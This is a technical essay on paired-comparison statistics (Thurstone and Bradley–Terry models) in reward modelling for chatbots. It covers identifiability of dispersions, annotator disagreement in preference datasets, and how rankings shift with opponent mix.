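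In *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007) use Tsai's results to explain that picking one member of a class takes n + 2 constraints for n responses. One constraint fixes the origin of the means and another fixes the unit. The remaining n, one for each row of the covariance matrix, fix the n numbers in d.

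### Two normalizations

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt meet the n + 2 requirement by treating the last response as a baseline. They fix its mean and its covariances with the other responses at 0, and fix its variance and that of the first response at 1. The remaining variances and covariances then have meaning only relative to the fixed ones, which makes them awkward to interpret.

Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández instead set every variance to 1, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix and makes it easier to read. They also set the last mean to 0 and make the first response's correlations with the others add up to 1.

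In the three-response example, the baseline convention gives variances of 1, 1 and 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between responses 1 and 2 and no correlation between either of them and response 3. The convention that sets every variance to 1 gives correlations of 0.71 and 0.29. Neither convention makes response 3 look contested. The second guarantees this because it turns any difference in dispersion into a difference in correlation.

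The baseline convention can also fail. If the developer lists response 3 first and response 1 last, response 2 would need a variance of −0.2, which is impossible. No member of the class satisfies the constraints, so the convention is not a true normalization.

Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández warn of a similar problem. Their model adds a separate random error to each comparison, because otherwise an annotator who judged every pair could never choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Setting the variance of that error to 1 restricts the model, rather than just choosing a unit, when all the utility variances are also fixed at 1. For example, if the true correlations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and the true error variance is 0.1, fixing both at 1 would require correlations of −3, −5 and −6, which are impossible because a correlation cannot be below −1.

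Even when every variance is 1, many correlation matrices fit equally well. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández give a formula for moving between them:

new correlation = 1 − c × (1 − old correlation)

The correlation matrix P becomes cP + (1 − c)11′, the means are multiplied by √c, and the error variances are multiplied by c. Any positive c is allowed as long as the new matrix is a valid correlation matrix.

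The researchers applied the formula to the choices of 96 female students, who said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. In the first solution, the correlation between preferences for Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton was −0.37. The researchers expected a stronger negative correlation, so they raised c to 1.10, the highest value the data allowed, and got −0.51. Setting c to 0.5 would have given +0.32. All three solutions fit the data equally well, so even the sign of the correlation depends on convention.

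The transformation also changed which correlations were statistically significant. In the first solution, preferences for the speed skater Bonnie Blair correlated significantly with preferences for four of the five other celebrities. After the transformation, none of the five correlations was significant.

### More unknowns than win rates

Once a convention fixes those n + 2 quantities, answers from annotators who each judge every pair can determine the rest. Anonymous win rates are not enough, because each one depends only on the ratio of a margin to the standard deviation of the difference.

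With free correlations, n responses have n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. Subtracting the n + 2 quantities fixed by convention leaves n − 2 more unknowns than win rates. Four responses give eight unknowns and six win rates, and a hundred give 5,048 unknowns and 4,950 win rates. Adding responses widens this gap, whereas under Case III it helps close it.

Thurstone's remedy in Case I is to assume a single correlation for all pairs, which gives nine unknowns and ten win rates for five specimens. Even then, the win rates don't always determine the unknowns. If the dispersions are equal, a common correlation has the same effect as a change of unit. For example, dispersions of 1 with a correlation of 0.5 give the same difference variance as independent utilities with dispersions of about 0.71.

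The shortfall affects margins as well as dispersions. Suppose four responses have means of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and independent utilities with dispersions of 1. The same six win rates also fit means of 0, 1, 2 and 4 if the utilities are correlated:

| Pair | Win rate of the better response | Difference variance with means 0, 1, 2, 3 | Difference variance with means 0, 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76% | 2 | 2 |
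| 2 and 3 | 76% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 76% | 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 92% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 92% | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 98% | 2 | 3.6 |

The gap between responses 3 and 4 could be twice as large as the others, even though Case V fits these win rates perfectly with evenly spaced responses. More disagreement about that pair could hide the larger gap.

One can build such an example by choosing new means in the same order and dividing each new margin by the pair's z-value to get the standard deviation of the difference. The only other requirement is that these standard deviations be consistent with some valid covariance matrix. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that with three or more responses, there are always infinitely many combinations of means and covariances that give the same win rates, even after normalization. In their simulations, a model trained on pairwise choices estimated nonzero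 correlations among independent utilities.

One solution is to restrict the correlations. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted correlated versions of Thurstone's model to 1.4 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They interpret the difference variances instead of the covariances, because these are the same for every equivalent covariance matrix. But without a restriction, votes on pairs would not identify the difference variances either.

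The paper's fullest model assumes that three shared factors produce all the correlations among 129 chatbots, so it needs only about 500 parameters in place of 8,385 variances and covariances. Its difference variances therefore depend on that assumption as well as on the votes. Allowing for covariance changed the rankings more than any other modelling choice, although the top chatbots kept their places.

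### A test that needs four responses

Independence is more than a convention, because it restricts the difference variances. Under Case III, each difference variance is the sum of two responses' variances. If one splits four responses into two pairs and adds the two difference variances, the total is the sum of all four variances, whichever way one splits them:

s²₁₂ + s²₃₄ = s²₁₃ + s²₂₄ = s²₁₄ + s²₂₃

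With the evenly spaced means in the table, all three sums are 4. With means of 0, 1, 2 and 4, they are 10, 6.5 and 5.6, so Case III would be wrong.

Three responses are too few for this test because their three difference variances can always be solved for the three individual variances, with σ₁₁ = (s²₁₂ + s²₁₃ − s²₂₃)/2 and similar formulas for the other two. The solved variances are all nonnegative as long as no difference variance exceeds the sum of the other two.

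The equalities can fail when one taste affects several responses. Suppose responses 1 and 2 are long, responses 3 and 4 are short, and all four have the same mean utility. Each response's utility has an independent part with variance 1. Annotators also differ in how much they like length, which adds a shared part with variance 1 to the utilities of both long responses. The variance of the utility difference is 2 for the two long responses, 2 for the two short ones, and 3 for each mixed pair. The sum is therefore 4 when the long responses are paired together and the short ones together, and 6 for each of the other two pairings.

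A developer who assumed independence and looked at only three responses at a time would get contradictory results. Among responses 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives the short response twice the variance of each long one. Among responses 1, 3 and 4, it gives the long response twice the variance of each short one. Whichever response is unlike the other two looks contested. A fourth rectangle could reveal the same kind of reversal in Tversky and Russo's experiment.

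Passing the test would not prove independence, because the equalities also hold if each covariance has the form dᵢ + dⱼ, as in the equal-variance version above. The test can rule out the whole equivalence class, but it cannot distinguish between the models in it.

Anonymous win rates are poor data for this test because they do not measure difference variances separately from mean differences. In the length example, every pair splits 50 to 50. With five or more responses of varied quality, a bad fit to Case III is evidence against it, but a good fit supports it only weakly, as the example with means of 0, 1, 2 and 4 shows.

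Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses works better than asking them to compare pairs, even if the annotators are anonymous. In the length example, annotators who saw responses 1, 2 and 3 would choose the short one 37% of the time and each long one 32% of the time, because the two long ones split the votes of annotators who prefer length. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that such choices identify the means and covariances once a normalization is fixed.

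They also tested how well models could predict a simulated person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When the options had equal means and strongly correlated utilities, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, and one trained on pairs 50%.

The other option is to have each annotator judge several pairs. How often the people who prefer response 1 to response 2 also prefer it to response 3 depends on the correlation between the two differences, which is

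(s²₁₂ + s²₁₃ − s²₂₃) / (2s₁₂s₁₃)

This is the law of cosines, with the standard deviations of the differences as the sides of a triangle. The three correlations determine the triangle's angles, which fix the ratios between its sides.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt had data of this kind from 294 Spanish students, who each judged all 21 pairs of seven compact cars. Independence places 14 restrictions on the 21 difference variances, and the data were clearly inconsistent with them. If a model is right, its fit statistic should be close to its degrees of freedom. The statistic was 431 on 218 degrees of freedom for Case III and 182 on 204 for the model with free correlations. A model with two shared factors fitted about as well as the free-correlation model, so a few common tastes may explain most of the dependence.

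### Do only differences matter?

The dispersions of individual responses arguably don't matter if the only task is to choose between responses. The independent and equal-variance versions give the same results for which response each annotator prefers, how strongly, and how the group splits. If a chatbot is trained to produce the response with the highest average reward, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which response that is.

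Differences are enough even for choosing a varied menu. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used sushi preference data to choose two kinds of sushi, aiming to maximise how much diners would like their favourite of the two, on average. A model without correlations chose fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. The model trained on best-of-three choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which many people dislike but some of those who care less for tuna enjoy.

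If two options have the same mean, the better of them is worth more than that mean by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of their difference. In the three-response example, offering responses 1 and 3 gains 0.89, compared with 0.56 for responses 1 and 2. The independent and equal-variance versions both give these figures.

But the reply fails for any rule that uses the dispersion of a single response. Suppose a developer wants to avoid divisive responses and scores each one by its mean minus its dispersion. If the means are 0, 0 and 0.5, response 3 comes last under the independent version, where the scores are −1, −1 and −1.5, but first under the equal-variance version, where they are −1.73, −1.73 and −1.23. A developer who applied this rule to a Gaussian reward model's output would be relying on an assumption about correlations that they could not check against the labels.

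One possible fix is to measure each person's utilities relative to that person's average over the whole list, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do. Both versions then give variances of 1, 1 and 2, so response 3 is contested relative to the list. But the result depends on what else is on the list. Adding a near-copy of response 3 lowers response 3's variance to about 1.1 and raises response 1's to about 1.6, so response 1 now looks more contested.

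Individual dispersions also matter when a developer decides whether a response is good enough to show. Suppose all three means are 1 and people dislike any response they value below zero. In the independent version, 31% of people dislike response 3 and 16% dislike response 1. In the equal-variance version, 28% dislike each. If the developer adds a refusal to the list, annotators can compare each response with getting no answer, so the question becomes one about differences in value. Ratings may also supply a zero point.

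Even when only differences in reward matter, anonymous win rates do not identify the size of those differences. In the example with four responses, the win rates show that response 4 is the best, but training on average reward also involves trade-offs between responses. The same win rates are consistent with mean rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and with mean rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. With the first set of means, a chatbot that gives response 2 half the time and response 4 half the time averages 2, the same as one that always gives response 3. With the second set, it averages 2.5, while the one that always gives response 3 still averages 2.

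## What does a typical human-feedback dataset pin down?

Estimating dispersions from win rates requires comparing at least four responses of varied quality with one another, even if their utilities are independent. Most reward-model datasets have only two responses per prompt, judged by one or a few people and never compared with responses to other prompts.

A typical human-feedback dataset doesn't determine the dispersion of any response, however many prompts it contains. A Gaussian reward model trained on it will still output a dispersion for each response, but that number depends on the network's design and initialization.

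### Two responses and a few votes

Liu and colleagues illustrate a typical record with an example from the PRISM dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer (Ramaphosa) and the rejected one. It gives a reward model trained on it no information about how much better the preferred answer was or whether other people would have agreed.

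Some newer datasets contain several judgments of each pair. The table includes four that Zhang and colleagues or Fang and colleagues used to study disagreement, with Chatbot Arena for comparison.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Judges per pair | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 people | Clearly better, slightly better or tied |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3 to 5 people | A 1–5 rating of each response, or a signed preference score |
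| HelpSteer3 | 2 | Several people | A signed preference score, with zero for a tie |
| PersonalLLM | About 8 | 10 reward models | A score for each response |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 1 user | Win, loss or tie |

Human-feedback datasets often leave out individual judgments. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 came with only one combined label per pair until Zhang and colleagues released the separate annotations. The public version of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, which reduced it from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000. Measuring disagreement in that version would therefore underestimate it.

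Fang and colleagues convert the judgments of each pair into a vote share, counting a tie as half a vote for each response. If two people prefer the first response and two call the pair a tie, the first response's share is 75%. Its share is also 75% if three people prefer it and one prefers the second, although only in this case do annotators prefer opposite responses.

A vote share also makes the labels anonymous, because it doesn't show which ones came from the same annotator, even if the original records did. PersonalLLM instead uses ten known reward models as judges, each of which scores every response. A researcher can therefore follow one judge from pair to pair, but disagreements between reward models may not resemble those between people.

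With so few votes, the share is a poor estimate of the win rate. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response, four of them vote and none calls a tie. All four will agree 16% of the time, and they will split evenly 35% of the time. Fang and colleagues discard even splits, which makes close pairs look less close than they are. In this example, the average share for the first response among the remaining pairs is 65% instead of 60%, which raises the Bradley–Terry target for the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.63.

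### What the labels encode

Unlimited votes would remove these sampling problems. Pukdee and colleagues showed that pairwise data would then give the probability that one response beats the other, for every prompt and every pair of responses that someone compared. They call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution, and it is all that the labels encode about preferences, whatever process produced the choices. Saravanan and colleagues started from this result to show that win rates do not determine persistent disagreement.

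Pukdee and colleagues also proved that the Bradley–Terry model fits these probabilities if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. With two responses per prompt, as in the usual design, this is always possible. For example, a 60 to 40 split has odds of 1.5, so the numbers 3 and 2 work, and the next prompt can have its own two numbers. Equal and unequal dispersions therefore both fit the data perfectly, and these data cannot show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

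Testing strong transitivity requires at least three responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example, detecting response X's violation took three comparisons: X against the weak reference, X against the middle reference, and the two references against each other. A dataset that compared X with only one of the references would show no sign of the violation.

Researchers also can't tell from the learned rewards whether the Bradley–Terry model fits. In a simulation with 16 responses to every prompt, Pukdee and colleagues created two sets of win rates, only one of which followed the model, and designed them to have the same best-fitting rewards. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to their targets in both cases. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was right and 6.6 when it was wrong. The misfit was visible only in the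 win rates, and it was visible there because each response had many opponents.

The Bradley–Terry model is appropriate if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently. This condition is hard to test directly on text, but the way developers produced the responses can be a warning sign. Pukdee and colleagues note that some datasets clearly violate the condition, for example when someone creates the better response by editing the worse one.

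### The Gaussian reward model

A Gaussian reward model has two output layers instead of one. Its underlying language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In the version Fang and colleagues describe, one linear layer converts the representation into the mean reward, r. A second linear layer produces the variance, s², using the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), to make its output positive.

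For a pair in which the first response has a vote share of v, the model calculates

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

loss = −v × ln Φ(z) − (1 − v) × ln(1 − Φ(z))

With a single label, the vote share v is 1 or 0. The loss depends on the two means and two dispersions only through z, and it is lowest when Φ(z) equals v. For a 60% share, any means and dispersions that make z about 0.25 fit equally well.

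Training has to end up at one of these solutions, and the starting point helps to determine which. Take a single pair and suppose that training adjusts the two means and two dispersions directly, in small steps down the slope of the loss. The slope of z with respect to each dispersion is

∂z/∂sᵢ = −z × sᵢ / (s₁² + s₂²)

Because this is proportional to sᵢ, every step changes both dispersions by the same percentage, so their ratio stays fixed. If the means start at zero and both dispersions start at 1, training on a 60% share ends with a margin of 0.35 and dispersions of 0.98. If the dispersions start at 3 and 1 instead, it ends with a margin of 0.79 and dispersions of 2.95 and 0.98. More training would not bring the two results together, because both already predict 60%.

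### A separate origin and unit for every prompt

Proposition 1 in Fang and colleagues' paper covers the familiar choice of one origin and one unit for the whole dataset. Within-prompt comparisons allow much more freedom, because both can be different for every prompt. For a prompt x, choose any number b(x) and any positive number c(x), and replace the outputs for all its responses with

new mean = c(x) × r + b(x)

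new dispersion = c(x) × s

In a comparison of two responses to that prompt, b(x) cancels from the difference between the means. The margin and the standard deviation of the difference are both multiplied by c(x), so z is unchanged. The labels for other prompts don't involve b(x) or c(x). Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary origin and unit, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts has 10,000 of each.

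In paired comparisons, a prompt on which annotators disagree about every response can look like one on which all the responses are nearly equal. Suppose three responses to a prompt for a poem have means of 0, 1 and 2 and dispersions of 4, while three responses to a prompt for a short factual summary have means of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and dispersions of 1. For both prompts, each response beats the next one down 57% of the time, and the best beats the worst 64% of the time. The margins and dispersions are four times as large for the poem, but no number of labels on these responses, or on further responses to the same prompts, would reveal that difference.

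With enough responses to a prompt, one can still tell which has the largest dispersion, because c(x) doesn't affect the ratios of dispersions within a prompt. Under Case III, eight responses leave 14 unknowns once the origin and unit are fixed, and comparing every pair gives 28 win rates. PersonalLLM has about eight responses per prompt, although its ten judges give only a coarse measure of each win rate. Two responses leave two unknowns, the margin and the ratio of the dispersions, but give only one win rate.

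The arbitrary origin does no harm in training a chatbot, which only has to choose between responses to the same prompt, but the arbitrary unit can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues describe the usual training objective as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot's behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. The same labels are consistent with a margin of 1 between two responses and with a margin of 0.25. If the responses start out equally likely and τ is 0.5, the larger margin raises the better one's probability to 88%, while the smaller raises it only to 62%.

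The unit also matters to a developer who uses a dispersion threshold to find contested prompts. Multiplying c(x) by four could move every response to a prompt from below the threshold to above it.

Comparisons across prompts could link the scales. Linking two prompts requires finding one shift and one change of unit, so it would take at least two such comparisons. But annotators would have to judge, for example, whether a poem is better as a poem than a summary is as a summary, and it is unclear how consistently they could do that. Fang and colleagues instead add labels that record whether each response clears two fixed quality thresholds.

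### Why a network still returns dispersions

In practice, a Gaussian reward model can't fit b(x) and c(x) independently for each prompt, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Changing the dispersions for one prompt also changes them for others with similar representations. This constraint can produce a single best-fitting set of dispersions even when the data alone wouldn't determine them.

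Suppose that, in a simplified reward model, a response's mean reward depends only on how many correct steps it contains, and its dispersion depends only on its length. When both responses to a prompt are short, the one with an extra correct step wins 76% of the time. When both are long, it wins only 60% of the time. If short responses have a dispersion of 1, the 76% win rate implies that a correct step is worth 1 unit. Because the model assumes that a step is worth the same in a long response, the 60% win rate implies that long responses have a dispersion of 2.8.

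An alternative formula gives every response a dispersion of 1 but lets a correct step be worth less in a long response. Fitting it to the same win rates gives such a step a value of 0.36. Both models predict win rates of 76% and 60%, but in the first, people disagree more about long responses, while in the second, they care less about an extra correct step in them.

Economists and statisticians call this identification by functional form. The estimate is unique only because the chosen formula rules out the alternatives, and a different formula that fits the labels equally well would give a different estimate.

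Every reward model relies on assumptions of this kind, because it can generalize from the responses people judged to those they didn't only by assuming that similar texts get similar rewards. New labels can test whether the predicted win rates generalize. If the model predicts that people will choose the better response 76% of the time in pairs it has not seen, and they choose it 60% of the time, the labels will reveal the error. But more labels of the same kind can't show whether long responses have a dispersion of 2.8 or 1, because both formulas predict the same answers.

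The developer could check the estimated dispersions by retraining the model from different starting points or with a different architecture. If the estimates changed a lot, the developer should not trust them. If they stayed the same, they would not be due to chance in one training run, but they could still reflect an assumption that all the networks share.

Whether a dataset identifies even the mean rewards depends on which class of reward functions a developer is willing to consider. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two reward functions in the class, they divide how much the functions differ on the margins of the pairs in the dataset by how much they differ on the responses in a test set. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio. If connectivity is zero, two reward functions can agree on every comparison in the data and still disagree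 about the test responses.

If each response can have any reward, the connectivity is zero whenever a test response has no chain of comparisons linking it to the other responses to its prompt. If the reward must be a linear function of a fixed representation, the same comparisons can have positive connectivity, because a label on one response gives information about weights shared by all responses.

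Even a linear model can have about as many weights as a dataset has pairs. Liu and colleagues list a representation of 4,096 numbers for the language model LLaMA 7B, so two linear layers on a representation of that size, one for the mean and one for the variance, have 8,192 weights. Fang and colleagues' processed version of MultiPref has about 8,000 pairs, each of which could supply at most one win rate. Fang and colleagues also train the underlying language model, which adds billions of weights.

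Pukdee and colleagues calculated connectivity for four real datasets and used 10,000 pairs from each to train a linear reward layer on a fixed representation. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, after another reward model had relabelled them. Connectivity varied about 18-fold between datasets of the same size. SHP had the highest connectivity and gave 78% accuracy, while the two datasets that concentrate on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 74% and 75%. UltraFeedback did best, at 82%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger reward margins. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, but the results fit the view that both the number of labels and coverage of the right kinds of response matter.

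### Can reward models detect disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether learned dispersions correspond to real disagreement. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, including cases in which one side had only a slight preference. They significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

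The causes of disagreement suggest that whole prompts can be contested. Three of the researchers classified samples of the disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% of the cases in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, while formatting contributed to 20% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. If a prompt has two reasonable interpretations, people may disagree about nearly every response to it. Within-prompt comparisons can't distinguish this pattern from nearly equal responses. Other disagreements had little to do with taste. Factual errors and other defects, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

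The researchers then trained several reward models and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset to see whether they could identify the pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair of this kind above a randomly chosen pair from the rest, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
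|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Every annotator's choice | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gaussian, independent utilities | Every annotator's choice, without ties or grades | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian, correlated utilities | Choices with ties and grades | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rating classifier | Ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

A small reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model predicted annotator disagreement no better than guessing.

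The Gaussian model trained only on choices scored 0.55, slightly better than guessing. But only about 55 of the 500 MultiPref pairs had significant preferences on both sides, so the standard error is about 0.04 and the result could easily be luck. The model also predicted individual annotators' choices correctly only 53% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 65% for the Bradley–Terry model. A Gaussian model can closely imitate Bradley–Terry by giving every response the same dispersion, so Thurstone's formula doesn't explain such a large loss of accuracy, and training probably went wrong.

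The better Gaussian model used more information than binary choices. It treated a utility difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. It also assumed a higher correlation between two responses if more annotators had called them tied. Its results therefore aren't evidence that dispersions can be estimated from binary choices.

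Another problem is that binary choices don't determine the score that Zhang and colleagues used to rank pairs for both Gaussian models. The score is the absolute margin minus a multiple of the two dispersions, and a lower score indicates more disagreement. Multiplying all the means and dispersions for one prompt by c(x) also multiplies its pairs' scores by c(x), which can move a pair up or down the ranking without changing the predicted probability of any binary choice. Any success the choices-only model had at ranking pairs from different prompts must therefore have come partly from its functional form. The researchers also tuned the multiple on 500 pairs for which they knew whether the annotators disagreed, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain that information.

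The rating classifier predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, so a predicted mixture of ones and fives can indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots, and inspected the 50 that seemed most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied with the request and others refused. Another eight prompts were underspecified. This suggests that ratings can help find contested prompts, although the researchers didn't report how often the same features occur in prompts chosen at random.

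Adding dispersions to reward models has done little to improve preference prediction. Evan Frick's 2025 thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, briefly discussed why Gaussian reward models are not identified. Fang and colleagues report that the thesis found these models comparable to Bradley–Terry models, and they found the same when they trained both on preferences alone. This is unsurprising with two responses per prompt. A Bradley–Terry model can already match any win rate by changing the reward gap, so a dispersion output cannot improve the fit to the training data. It could still improve predictions for new responses if dispersions followed simpler patterns than margins do, but equal accuracy is no evidence that the estimated dispersions are right.

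### Designs with many opponents

Two applications of Thurstone's model avoid the two-response limit by comparing the same items repeatedly. In Chatbot Arena, the items are whole chatbots, and voters compare each one with many others. The votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed covered 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairings of 129 chatbots.

They call the variances of the differences between chatbots "unique and identifiable", but the votes alone can't determine them because there are more unknowns than win rates. Each of the 3,455 pairings has a difference variance, and each of the 129 chatbots has a mean. Fixing an origin and a unit leaves 3,582 unknowns, 127 more than the number of win rates. For example, moving the top chatbot a little further ahead of the rest and increasing its difference variances to match would leave every win rate the same.

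Their model with three shared factors has 645 parameters. Eight are redundant, because changing the origin, changing the unit, shifting each of the three factors, and rotating the factors in three ways don't affect the predictions. The remaining 637 unknowns are far fewer than the win rates, so the votes could determine the difference variances within this model.

A simpler version of their model drops the factors and gives each chatbot its own dispersion, as Case III does, but uses a logistic curve. Leaving out ties, it improved the average log-likelihood by about 0.0005 per vote over the Bradley–Terry model, or about 550 in total over roughly 1.1 million wins and losses. If all the dispersions were equal, the 128 additional free parameters would be expected to improve the total by only about 64. The dispersions therefore look unequal for these chatbots, although other departures from the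 Bradley–Terry model could produce some of the improvement. The improvement per vote is tiny, at less than a tenth of a percent of the loss.

Each vote on a chatbot concerns a different conversation, so the chatbot's dispersion includes variation in its performance from one prompt to the next. A chatbot that writes excellent code and terrible poetry would have a large dispersion even if everyone agreed about every answer. A developer therefore could not use even a well-estimated dispersion to decide whether people disagree about a particular response.

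The items in Mazeika and colleagues' study of language models' preferences are fixed descriptions of outcomes. In every comparison, the model chooses which state of the world it would prefer, so any of the 500 outcomes can be paired with any other. There are 124,750 possible pairs, and Case III has only 998 unknowns. All the outcomes share a single origin and unit. If the independence assumption holds, this design can identify the variances that ordinary reward data leave undetermined.

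These variances include the effect of option order as well as the instability of one model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the answers, so a model that always picked the option labelled A would have a 50% win rate for every pair, as if it were indifferent. If a model did this only for hard comparisons, those win rates would move closer to 50%, and the change could appear as larger variances in Thurstone's formula.

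More capable models create the opposite problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers, and that the chance of a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest. Lopsided win rates are hard to measure with few repetitions. Autenrieth used ten repetitions per pair. An option with a true win rate of 98% would win all ten 82% of the time, and would then look the same as one that never loses. If a model's answers never varied, every win rate would be 0 or 100%, and the comparisons would determine the order of the outcomes but not the margins or the dispersions.

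## What goes wrong when disagreement is read as a small margin?

A Bradley–Terry reward model can predict a close vote only by giving the two responses similar rewards. If the vote was close because people disagreed, the reward gap is smaller than the average difference in value. The gap can also have the wrong sign, and it can depend on which other responses each response was compared with.

### Shrinking the gap

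Suppose each annotator's choices between two responses follow a Bradley–Terry model with that annotator's own reward gap. If every annotator has a gap of 1 in favour of the first response, that response wins 73% of the time, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives a gap of 1. If half the annotators have a gap of 4 and the other half a gap of −2, the average is still 1, but the first response wins only 55% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.2.

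The logistic curve flattens out at both ends, so strong preferences count for little more than moderate ones. Raising an annotator's gap from 1 to 4 increases the chance of a vote for the first response by 25 percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to −2 reduces that chance by 61. The fitted lead can also have the opposite sign from the average gap. If 60% of annotators have a gap of 3 and 40% have a gap of −5, the average gap is −0.2, but the first response wins 57% of the time and gets a fitted lead of 0.3.

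Fang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares learned smaller reward gaps than models trained on the majority's choice. The gaps can also shrink on pairs that nobody disagrees about. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref pairs in which no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On these pairs, training on every label instead of the majority's lowered the model's average confidence in its preferred response from 79% to 67%.

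Training the chatbot can remove the doubt that a small reward gap is meant to express. A 60 to 40 split among annotators corresponds to a gap of 0.41. If the two responses start out equally likely and the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot has a weight τ of 0.1, training on that gap raises the probability of the preferred response to 98%.

### Weak and strong opponents

The earlier responses X and Y both beat the middle reference 60% of the time, but X has a higher mean (0.8 versus 0.36) and three times the dispersion. Suppose a developer compares X and Y only with the weak and strong references, and fixes the three references' rewards at −2.5, 0 and 2.5, which roughly fit the references' results against one another. The table shows the Bradley–Terry rewards X and Y would get with unlimited labels.

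| Share of weak opponents | X's average win rate | Y's average win rate | X's reward | Y's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 95% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 70% | 75% | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 58% | 54% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 47% | 33% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 35% | 12% | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Y's reward barely varies, while X's varies by almost 3. Y ranks above X if more than about 62% of the opponents are weak, even though X has the higher mean. More labels from the same mix would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

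When each prompt has two responses, the reward a model learns for a divisive style of writing depends on which responses that style was usually compared with, because the model generalizes across prompts. If a developer collected early comparisons from a weak chatbot and later ones from a strong one, the ranking of two styles could reverse without anyone's tastes changing.

The statistician Frederick Mosteller analysed this kind of error for Case V in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951). He supposed that all specimens but one have the same dispersion, and that the analyst assumes they all do. The usual Case V solution averages each specimen's z-values. The other specimens keep their correct relative spacing, but the exceptional one is misplaced unless its mean equals the average of the others.

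Suppose one of n specimens has dispersion σ and the rest have dispersion 1, and let k = √(2/(1 + σ²)). The solution multiplies the distances between ordinary specimens by (n − 1 + k)/n, and the aberrant specimen's distance from their average by k. For X and three references, these factors are 0.86 and 0.45, so X appears at only about half its true distance from the references' average.

If the references have means of −4, −2 and 0, the analyst places X at −0.55, below the reference at 0, even though X beats that reference 60% of the time. If the means are 0, 2 and 4, the analyst places X at 1.38. The analyst would place Y at 0.36 with either set of references.

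### First choices

A large dispersion can also help a response. In *The Prediction of Choice* (1945), Thurstone considered how to predict people's first choices among several options from each option's mean and dispersion. A divisive response with a mean of 0 and a dispersion of 3 would lose by about 46 to 54 to each of two rivals with means of 0.3 and dispersions of 0.5. But if annotators chose among all three, it would get 42% of first choices and each rival would get 29%.

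The two rival responses split the first choices of annotators who don't much like the divisive response. About half of the annotators rank the divisive response last, and few rank it in the middle. Against nine such rivals, it would still get about 36% of first choices, while each rival would get 7%.

The way a developer turns choices into pairs can therefore change how the responses rank. Suppose each annotator picks a favourite from the three responses, and the developer records that the favourite beat each of the other two. The divisive response appears to beat each rival 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model would rank it first. If the same annotators compared the responses two at a time, it would rank last. Complete rankings avoid the problem because they also show which of the two rejected responses each annotator preferred.

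### The Borda count

The average win rates in the table for X and Y are Borda counts, a type of score used in voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues define a response's Borda count as the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. They proved that standard preference training ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any reward.

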